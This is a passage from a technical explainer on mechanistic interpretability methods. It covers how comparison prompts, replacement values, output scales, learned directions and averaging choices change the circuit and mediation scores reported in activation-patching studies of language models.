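| **Robust model** | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ties arise partly because Elimadi tested a coarse grid of circuit sizes. At 95%, the standard model's circuit is eight times as large as the robust model's and contains about half of the network's 32,491 connections. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, and by that rule the robust model never needs more connections than the standard one. A threshold of 70% would support the opposite conclusion, because the standard model has the smaller circuit at that level.

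## The comparison prompt, the replacement value and the output scale

The duplicate-token and induction heads in the indirect object circuit detect that a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from two kinds of sentence. Outputs from sentences with the repeated name in a different position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads does. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions reduced it by less than 8% as much. The results differ because these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, which only the first kind of sentence changed.

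A recovery score is therefore a share of the difference between two prompts. Anything the prompts have in common drops out of the total effect, even if the model can't do the task without it. So in Heimersheim and Nanda's Colosseum example, comparing the prompt with its Italian version may miss the parts of the model that recall facts.

### Three names or two

Researchers commonly compare the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with one of two others. The first has three unrelated names. The second swaps the two names, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary bought flowers for".

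When the comparison prompt has three different names, none of them repeats, so noising can reveal the heads that detect repetition. But the names also change, so a high score doesn't show whether a head carries a name or helps to select one. When the names are swapped instead, the first name is still the one that repeats, and only its identity changes. This comparison traces the names without changing the position signal, which is probably why the induction heads rank so low in it.

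The choice of comparison prompt also changes the denominator, which is the total effect. GPT-2 small scores about 3.6 on the clean prompt and close to 0 on the three-name prompt, so the total effect is about 3.6 points. On the swapped prompt, it should favor "John" by as much as it favored "Mary" on the clean prompt, giving a score of about −3.6 and a total effect of about 7.1. A head that moves the score by 1 point therefore accounts for 28% of the behavior when the comparison is the three-name prompt and 14% when it is the swapped prompt.

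Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested two further comparisons on 500 prompts. They restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average head's:

| Change to the clean prompt | Name movers detected | Inhibition heads detected | Negative name movers detected |
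|---|---|---|---|
| **The second "John" becomes "Mary"** | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| **The first "John" and "Mary" become unrelated names** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

A researcher who made only the second change would find the heads that copy names but miss all the heads that steer those copying heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words in turn when a task allows it.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting by comparing "The number of a's in apple is" with prompts that changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. Changing only the word leaves out components that deal with the letter alone, and vice versa.

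### The 87% and its alternatives

In 2022, Wang and colleagues reported that their 26-head circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect object task. Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages had lowered the mean logit difference by 0.46 from 3.56. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much such a score depends on the circuit and how much on the test. They identified six choices that researchers make:

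| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| **Granularity** | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons or finer units |
| **Type of component** | Nodes (whole outputs), edges (single connections) or complete paths |
| **Replacement value** | Zero, a mean, noise or a value from another prompt |
| **Token positions** | All positions, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| **Direction** | Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one |
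| **Set** | Patching the circuit or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then kept the indirect object circuit fixed and varied the test. The original test had replaced nodes with means and distinguished between token positions. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using values from individual three-name prompts instead of means lowered it, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A score below 0% means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one. The test that best matched the original hypothesis, which specified edges at particular token positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

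Smaller details also affected the circuit's score. It was higher on prompts where the repeated name came first, and it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement means. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher score.

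Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit could therefore match the model on average and still differ from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems in two other circuits. One helps a small model complete documentation for Python functions, and it did much better when they replaced edges with means than with values from another prompt. The other helps a 2.8-billion-parameter model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, its accuracy was about 33%, which is chance for three sports. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy was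 0% because it named the other sport. The baseline for this circuit therefore depends on the replacement value. They acknowledge that the researchers who studied this circuit wanted to locate factual recall and had not claimed to find the complete circuit.

### A known program with two correct circuits

These results might only mean that some tests are better than others, and that the best one would reveal the true circuit. Miller and colleagues tested this with Tracr, which compiles a known program into a transformer. One of their programs reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections, from the input to an attention head, only to transmit the characters' positions.

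Those positions are the same for every input, so nothing changes if researchers replace the connection's value with its value from another input, and they leave the connection out of the circuit. If they replace the value with zero instead, they remove position information that the head needs, so they include the connection.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic search methods against the circuit that includes this connection, which they treated as correct. The methods replaced values with those from other inputs, or approximated this replacement, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and tested all three against the circuit that matches this kind of replacement. All three recovered that circuit perfectly, and also the matching circuit for a second program.

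Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine a best circuit, because the replacement value partly determines the task. The compiled program supports this well. Everyone can read it, yet the disagreement about the connection remains, so knowing more about the mechanism wouldn't settle it.

### Later confirmation

Newer and larger models have since shown the same sensitivity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested each circuit twice, first keeping only its selected edges, then keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

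It also did not show how interchangeable the circuits were. Circuits extracted with common words had different edges from those extracted with rare words, but each set also worked on the words used to extract the other. Makou and colleagues suggest that search methods pick one of many equivalent circuits. If so, a high score shows that a circuit is sufficient under a particular test, not that it is the only one.

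The replacement value can matter as much as the type of component. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit with 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model, that had a faithfulness of 0.95 with specially constructed prompt pairs. Its faithfulness was poor when the replacement values were zeros or dataset means. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models to concentrate a behavior in fewer edges and tests the circuits with values from corrupted prompts. When the researchers used means instead, the Python documentation circuit scored 0.00 in two models but still scored 0.92 in a third.

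### What each replacement removes

The differences are easier to predict from what each replacement removes:

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | The pathway's whole output, including any constant part | Nothing |
| **Mean over a set of prompts** | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
| **Value from a comparison prompt** | Whatever differs between the two prompts | What they share, plus the comparison prompt's own information |
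| **Noise on the input's word vectors** | An uncertain amount of information about those words | The other words, plus distorted signals |

Zero is the most thorough replacement, but it has no special meaning in the model's computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to measure how necessary and how specific circuits are, then repeats the main experiments with mean values as a check. Some researchers instead search for the constant that reduces the model's performance least. This measures how well the model can perform without the information in the pathway, since later components still receive the best available constant.

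A mean can remove more relevant information than a comparison prompt does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which the two prompts in each pair share a variable name, but the name differs between pairs. Patching between the two prompts leaves the name unchanged, so it misses the part of the circuit that carries the name. A mean over all the prompts removes the name and exposes that part. The paper finds that using means produces much more complete circuits.

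Noise is the hardest replacement to interpret. Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' factual recall experiment on 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighboring MLPs at a time. The restored effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but the peak was barely noticeable when they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a similar subject.

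Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. For addition and subtraction in a 6-billion-parameter model, replacing the numbers in the prompt gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified mostly different attention heads.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation, and they found some evidence of this in the indirect object circuit. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. Adding noise to the second "John" changed this to 26% on the right name and 21% on the wrong one. Restoring the inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% when the corrupted prompt contained a real name instead of noise. Recovery was probably lower with noise because the name movers no longer responded normally to the restored heads.

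### Certifying a range of replacements

Researchers can require a circuit to work for a whole range of replacement values rather than just one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan do this for small image-processing networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). They connect a copy of the circuit to the full network. The circuit receives the image under study, while the components outside it take the values that the full network produces on a second image. A verification program then tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's original output for every choice of second image in a continuous region.

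The researchers also tested circuits found with zeros or means against such a range. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits passed, depending on the dataset and the replacement. The certified circuits all passed, because they were built to, and were about the same size. On one standard set of photographs, they averaged 65.6 components, compared with 65.1 for circuits found with zeros and 64.1 for those found with means.

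Finding a certified circuit for the photographs took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for an ordinary one, and current verification programs can't handle the largest models. The guarantee covers only the region that the researchers chose. For instance, it would not cover replacing the outside components' values with zero if no image in the region sets them to zero. Certification therefore supports a stronger claim than a single comparison does, but the claim is still relative to a defined family of comparisons.

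### The same four runs on five scales

Even after researchers fix the prompts and the replacement value, the share depends on how they measure the output, as it did for heart attack risks and odds. Suppose the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one is −4 in the corrupted run, 2 in the clean run and −1 in both mixed runs. If these are the only two possible answers, the logit difference Y gives the right one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−Y). The results on five scales are:

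| Outcome score | Y00 | Y01 and Y10 | Y11 | PIE / TE | TIE / TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit difference** | −4 | −1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| **Probability of the right answer** | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 29% | 71% |
| **Logarithm of that probability** | −4.02 | −1.31 | −0.13 | 70% | 30% |
| **KL divergence from the clean run** | 3.18 | 0.83 | 0 | 74% | 26% |
| **Accuracy (1 if the right answer ranks first)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

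On the logit scale, the pathway and the rest of the model each add 3 points, whichever becomes clean first. On the probability scale, the first 3 points raise the probability by 25 percentage points and the second 3 raise it by 61. On the log-probability scale, the first 3 points have the larger effect, because the logarithm stretches differences between small probabilities. KL divergence gives a similar result in this example. When measured by accuracy, the whole effect comes from whichever part becomes clean last, because only that change makes the right answer the model's top choice.

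The interaction also depends on the output scale. It is zero for logits, 42% of the total effect for probabilities and −39% for log probabilities. The same pathway would look additive on the logit scale, like part of an AND on the probability scale, and like part of an OR on the log probability scale.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a roughly linear function of the final stream. A component that always adds the same amount in favor of "Mary" therefore gets about the same score whatever the other components do. But they note that adding 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

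Probabilities can also hide components that work against the right answer, because a probability can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 3%. No head could lower that by more than 3 percentage points, and Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability. With three unrelated names, the probability was 0.05% and they missed both. They found both heads in each case when they used the logit difference.

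The output scale can affect where a fact seems to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLPs at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. With replaced subjects, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large by logit difference. Probability therefore gives much stronger support than logit difference for the conclusion that the model retrieves facts mainly at the last token.

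The logit difference can also reward a patch that only breaks the model. In the worked example, a patch that left the model with no preference between the two answers would raise the score from −4 to 0, a recovery of 4/6 = 67%. Researchers can catch this by checking each answer separately, since a broken model usually spreads its probability over many words and gives little to the right one. The problem is smaller with a three-name prompt, where the corrupted score is already near 0, so losing all preference brings almost no recovery.

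Datta and colleagues use both scales in their study of letter counting. They measure restoration with logit differences because small changes in the logits can make probabilities jump. They use probabilities to measure how strongly the final layers favor a wrong answer over the right one.

### One protocol or several questions

Researchers could agree on a standard protocol, which would make studies easier to compare and leave less room to pick a flattering test. A single circuit could have 64 different scores even if each of the six choices that Miller and colleagues list had only two options. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing key words with similar ones and measuring the logit difference.

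Some of the choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that if researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should test it by replacing edges, and if they specify token positions, they should test those positions. Similarly, averaging over more prompts gives a more reliable replacement mean. Standards would help in these cases.

A standard comparison prompt is harder to justify. If everyone swapped the two names, the induction heads would look unimportant in every study, and the studies would agree only because they all missed the heads' contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small prompt changes to study single components and broad ones to check a complete circuit. The choice of replacement value also depends on the question. Miller and colleagues suggest zeros for researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all,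 and mean activations for those who only want to explain which name it outputs.

A fixed protocol is still useful within a study. *Circuit Condensation* uses the same replacement for every circuit whose size it compares, and doesn't claim that the circuits would work with all other activity set to zero. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) includes the patching method in what it evaluates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching them in two directions, and measures how much the effect depends on the replacement.

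Researchers could dismiss any test their circuit fails by arguing that each protocol measures something different. That argument is fair only if they also narrow their claim. The memorization circuit's score of 0.95 supports the claim that its 141 edges carry most of the difference between the constructed prompts, but not the broader claim that those edges are enough to reproduce memorized text, because the circuit did poorly when the researchers replaced the rest of the model's activity with zeros or means.

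## When the pathway is a direction in activation space

The output of a single head or layer can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers also patch part of an activation instead of all of it. They choose a direction, represented by a vector v of length 1, and swap only the activation's coordinate along it:

patched activation = corrupted activation + (c − k) × v

Here c and k are the coordinates of the clean and corrupted activations along v, each computed as the dot product of v with the activation. The part of the activation at right angles to v keeps its corrupted value.

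Suppose an activation is (4, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run. Along the direction (1, 0), the coordinates are 4 and 0, so patching the clean coordinate into the corrupted run gives (4, 1). Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the coordinates are 3.54 and 0.71. Patching adds the difference of 2.83 along the diagonal, which raises each number by 2 and gives (2, 3). The second number is now 3, although it is 1 in both original runs.

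### A direction the model does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this side effect can produce a misleading recovery score. In the two-number example, suppose that later layers ignore the first number and respond only to the second. The clean prompt gets its higher score by some other route, where r is 1 if the rest of the model is clean and 0 if it is corrupted:

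score = 4 × r + 2 × (second number − 1)

The clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run scores 0. Patching clean values into the corrupted run gives:

| What is patched | Resulting activation | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole activation** | (4, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| **First number** | (4, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| **Second number** | (0, 1) | 0 | 0% |
| **Diagonal (0.71, 0.71)** | (2, 3) | 4 | 100% |
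| **Diagonal (0.71, −0.71)** | (2, −1) | −4 | −100% |

Makelov and colleagues would call the first number disconnected, because nothing later uses it, and the second dormant, because it could change the output but doesn't differ between the prompts. The first diagonal combines the two, so its coordinate differs between the prompts because of the disconnected number and affects the output because of the dormant one.

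Patching in both directions doesn't reveal the problem. Corrupting the first diagonal in the clean run gives (2, −1) and lowers the score from 4 to 0. The denoising recovery and the noising loss are therefore both 100%, and the interaction is zero, even though swapping the whole activation has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object task, the name movers use a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers looked for this signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP that seemed to play no significant part in the task, and another in the residual stream just after that MLP.

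Their two prompts differed only in the order of the first two names, so the right answer was the same for both and the total effect was close to zero. They therefore measured the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers either name, and a larger fall means that it prefers the wrong one.

| What is patched | MLP | Residual stream |
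|---|---|---|
| **Whole activation** | −8% | 124% |
| **Trained direction** | 47% | 141% |
| **Trained direction without its disconnected part** | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, but the residual stream direction keeps most of its effect without the part that the three name movers don't read. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions can't affect anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

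They conclude that such directions probably exist in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend patching the residual stream instead and running further experiments to check what a direction does. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches the residual stream, as they recommend. It also chooses subspaces (sets of directions) that depend little on one another, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

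### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. The network copies its input x to two hidden units, h1 and h3, while h2 stays at 0, and its output is 2 × h2 + h3. The signal passes through h3, and patching h3 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. But if they first remove the disconnected part of the h3 direction, the output rises only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase.

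The 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is less than 1. Rescaling that vector to length 1 raises the output to 5, so h3 passes the test, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The misleading diagonal through h1 and h2 also passes, so removing the disconnected part doesn't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, with or without rescaling. The test is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2 small, where even patching the whole activation didn't move the output toward the wrong name.

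Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction with the 47% effect changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three such effects together would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could succeed just by producing one particular answer.

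Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole activation when the change is small enough for a linear approximation. In the two-number example, the diagonals' effects of 100% and −100% add up to 0%. A direction's effect can therefore exceed that of the whole activation only if the remaining directions together move the output the opposite way.

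In six small models, patching a direction trained with the usual version of DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the trained direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. All the sites were in the residual stream, so patching there doesn't prevent the problem. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered a success had a larger effect than the whole activation, 141% compared with 124%.

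Most of the excess comes from the training objective. DAS is usually trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which rewards ever larger effects. At the last state before the output, patching the whole activation gives exactly the total effect, but the trained directions typically reached 1.6 to 3 times that, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the total effect, the typical error was 3%. The excess from the usual objective remained on new prompts.

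These results don't settle whether "illusion" is the right word. A direction with a large effect shows where an intervention can succeed. But a mediation share is supposed to describe the route the model uses, and a direction is poor evidence of that route if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

### Activations outside the normal range

The patched activation (2, 3) never occurs in either original run. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied when such departures from natural activations matter and gave a simple proof that they are hard to avoid. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only boxes whose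 sides are parallel to the patched axes avoid this. In language models, three common types of intervention, including DAS, moved activations away from their natural distribution.

A departure from natural activations can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, or if those layers depend only on the sign of a number and the patch doesn't change the sign. The danger is that a patch may activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

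One example is a small network that sorts activations of four numbers into classes A and B. One of its units outputs h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 if this is positive and 0 otherwise, and it outputs 0 for every natural input. A patch that adds the average difference between the classes to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer A. Because the patch works through a unit that natural inputs never activate, the result doesn't show that the network normally uses the average difference to recognize class A. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces the expected answer in some contexts and a third, unrelated answer in others.

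To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training. The penalty pulls each patched activation toward the average of natural activations that represent the same values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. But the penalty also discourages harmless departures, and a hidden pathway may still open even when the distance is smaller.

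*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a similar check into software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The software flags patched activations that are far from natural ones and classifies them as harmful if they have a large effect. This rule could miss patches whose effect appears only in other contexts.

### Swapping the authority of a source

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) patched directions to study what determines whether a model relies on its prompt. They gave models false statements such as "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple", then asked what color grass is. The models followed the prompt more often when it sounded authoritative.

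The researchers found a direction for authority using other prompts, in which the statement was true. At each of eight layers, they subtracted the average activation for low-authority statements from the average for high-authority ones. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. This shows that the direction can control the choice, but the added change was much larger than the natural difference between low- and high-authority statements.

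They therefore swapped the natural coordinates between matched high- and low-authority prompts at all eight layers. They summarized the results as gap closure:

gap closure = (rise in low-authority runs + fall in high-authority runs) / original gap

If the high-authority run is the clean run, the rise is the PIE, the fall is the TIE and the original gap is the total effect (TE). Gap closure is therefore (PIE + TIE) / TE. At 100%, the model follows the false statement equally often on both groups of prompts after the swaps. A complete transfer in both directions would give 200%, because each group's rate would move across the whole gap.

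The paper also uses a mediation index, which is half the gap closure and equals the average of the two patching directions. The abstract says that the swaps reproduce 30–68% of the shift due to authority, but this is gap closure. On the mediation index, the range is 15–34%. The results are easier to compare with both measures side by side:

| Swap | Gap closure | Mediation index |
|---|---|---|
| **Colors, Qwen2.5-7B** | 68% | 34% |
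| **Colors, Llama-3.1-8B** | 56% | 28% |
| **Colors, OLMo-2-7B** | 30% | 15% |
| **Materials, direction from materials** | 57% | 29% |
| **Materials, direction from colors** | 9% | 4% |
| **New color subjects, 1 dimension** | 65% | 33% |
| **New color subjects, 2 dimensions** | 138% | 69% |
| **New color subjects, 4 dimensions** | 167% | 84% |

Shih and colleagues report the first five rows as gap closure and the last three as the halved index. The effect for two dimensions (69%) is therefore twice as large as the effect in the first row (68%), even though the percentages are nearly equal.

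The two rows for materials come from questions about what objects are made of. The direction learned from colors had little effect on these questions. But inserting rescaled coordinates from color prompts along the direction learned from materials closed 68% of the gap. The coordinates therefore transferred between the tasks much better than the direction did.

In another test using facts about states and countries, an authority direction learned from one kind of fact distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other kind. But swapping it at any single layer barely affected the answers, so a direction can represent authority reliably without having much influence on the model's choice.

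For the last three rows, the researchers swapped more dimensions. They chose the dimensions using 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 new subjects. The mediation index rose from 33% to 84%, which looks like a much more complete account of authority.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with shuffled authority labels. With two dimensions, the shuffled labels did at least as well as the real ones in all 99 random draws, and with four dimensions they did so in 66 of 99. The added dimensions affect the answer, but finding them doesn't require correct authority labels. These dimensions might carry the answer the model is about to give. A high share therefore shows that swapping a subspace has an effect, but not that the subspace is specific to the concept it's named after.

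### Controls and how they fail

Researchers use several controls to test a direction, and each rules out a different explanation:

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched random directions** | Any similar swap would have the same effect | The direction may carry a related concept |
| **Shuffled labels** | The fitting method finds effective directions whatever the labels | The labels may coincide with another difference between the prompts |
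| **Held-out items** | The direction works only on the examples used to find it | The direction may open a route the model doesn't normally use |

It matters how closely a control matches the real direction. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches activations between a model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Patching an eight-dimensional "think subspace" from the original model into the trained one closed 75% of the accuracy gap. A random subspace widened the gap by 3%, but a subspace of the directions along which activations vary most closed 22% of it. Patching from the trained model into the original gave 50%, 10% and 25% respectively, so the think subspace had only twice the effect of the high-variance subspace.

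Shih and colleagues also tested their single authority direction against tougher controls, each made by taking the difference between two real activations and removing the part along the authority direction. In Qwen, the mediation index was 0.35 for the authority direction and at most 0.049 for these controls, a ratio of about 7, though another table in the paper gives the ratio as 18. In Llama and OLMo, the authority direction had only 2.9 and 2.2 times the effect of the strongest of these controls, so the evidence that the direction is specific to authority is weaker in those models.

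A random control can also overturn a result. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction seemed to flip 23% of its replies between refusal and compliance. A follow-up compared this direction with 20 random directions of the same length. The harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while the random directions flipped up to about 61% with a smaller push and 83% with a larger one.

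Controls can also fail to distinguish real directions from random ones. Researchers often draw random directions that vary in the same way as a model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of that variation, so almost all the random directions pointed largely along it. Reblitz-Richardson used such directions to test how much of a given direction lies inside a subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. A real direction had to score above 0.92, so even the maximum score would beat the threshold by only 0.08.

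Rescaling every dimension to the same variance helped but didn't resolve every case. The problem was much milder at the last token before the model's answer. Shih and colleagues took their controls from the last token of the prompt, so the problem may not have affected them much.

Activations at the last token vary in few dimensions, effectively about 15 in OLMo-3-7B, where even random directions overlapped substantially with any subspace. Directions known to represent moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 on a test for moral content, below the 0.56 threshold set by random directions. When a test misses directions known to lie in the subspace, a low score is no evidence that another direction lies outside it. Reblitz-Richardson therefore recommends testing known directions first.

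A patch can also seem to fail because the outcome has no room to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, one patch sometimes raised a measure of refusal and sometimes lowered it. The model already refused these prompts 83% to 100% of the time. The same patch had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgments, so the patch was working. A calculation from the existing data showed that no feasible number of more prompts of the same kind would have given a clear result. Reblitz-Richardson recommends using prompts that the model refuses about half the time, and checking a second outcome that the patch should also affect.

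## Averaging over prompts and stating uncertainty

Researchers usually measure a pathway's effect on many pairs of prompts and then report one percentage. They can calculate it in two ways, which sometimes give very different results. Suppose an experiment has only two pairs:

| | Indirect effect | Total effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First pair** | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| **Second pair** | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000% |
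| **Average** | 4.5 | 5.05 | 540% |

Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 4.5 / 5.05 = 89%. Averaging the two shares gives 540%.

The ratio of averages is the pathway's share of the total effect summed over all prompts. If every total effect is positive, it is also an average of the individual shares, weighted by total effect. Here the first pair has 99% of the weight. The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, so it describes the pathway's share on an average prompt. But a prompt with almost no total effect then counts as much as any other, and its share can be enormous, like the outliers that Miller and colleagues found.

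Averaging individual ratios over more prompts may not make the estimate more reliable. If the numerator and denominator are normally distributed, some denominators fall arbitrarily close to zero, so the average of the ratios has no true value to converge to (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007, *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*). In *Ratios*, Franz (2007) simulated such data with 500 pairs per experiment. The average of ratios varied far more than the ratio of averages, and in some settings it was consistently too high or too low. Trimming the most extreme ratios reduced the scatter but not the bias.

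Both summaries can mislead if a pathway's share depends on the size of the total effect. Suppose a head's indirect effect is 1 point plus 30% of the total effect. Its share is then 130% on prompts with a total effect of 1 point and 40% on prompts with a total effect of 10. Franz describes the same problem in medicine, where dividing the heart's stroke volume by body weight made the average light person look above normal and the average heavy person look below normal. Plotting indirect effects against total effects shows whether the points lie on a line through zero, which they must for a single share to fit all the prompts.

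### Effects that cancel across prompts

A pathway can help on some prompts and hurt on others. Three invented heads show what different summaries reveal:

| | Effect on individual prompts | Signed mean | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head A** | +1 on every prompt | 1 | 1 |
| **Head B** | +2 on half, −2 on the other half | 0 | 2 |
| **Head C** | +10 on one prompt in ten, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 |

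The signed mean is the head's net effect on the average score. Head B's signed mean is zero, although the head changes the score on every prompt. It might always favor the name that comes first in the sentence, which raises the score when that name is the answer and lowers it when it isn't.

The mean absolute effect shows that head B is active, but not whether it helps or hurts. It is also positive for any head whose effect fluctuates slightly around zero, so a small value is weak evidence that a head matters. Dividing it by the total effect doesn't give a share of the behavior, because head B would get a large share even though its net contribution is zero.

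Neither mean distinguishes head A from head C, so researchers need the full distribution. It would show that head C does nothing on 90% of prompts, and researchers could then look for what the other 10% have in common. Such variation is normal in real circuits. For most heads in the indirect object circuit, the PIE varied between prompts by more than its mean.

### Dropping, clipping and ranking

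Researchers who average individual shares have to decide how to handle extreme values. In the first example, dropping the second pair gives 80%, while clipping its share to 100% gives an average of 90%.

Dropping prompts with tiny total effects is defensible if researchers choose the cutoff in advance and limit their claim to prompts where the behavior is clear. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They used only pairs of charts that both models read correctly, which should keep most total effects well away from zero. They did not clip the shares, and they checked that no total effect was smaller than 0.000001. That check prevents division by zero, but a total effect of 0.01 would pass it and turn a change of 0.1 points into a share of 1,000%.

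Niu and colleagues also compared pathways on the same questions. In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring the image information around the changed top of a bar recovered 78% of the effect on average, compared with 33% for the unchanged body of the bar. The average difference within a question was 45.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 43.0 to 47.8.

Clipping negative shares to zero biases the average upward. If a pathway's share is −50% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, the average is zero, but clipping raises it to 25%. Clipping also removes the evidence that the pathway works against the behavior on some prompts.

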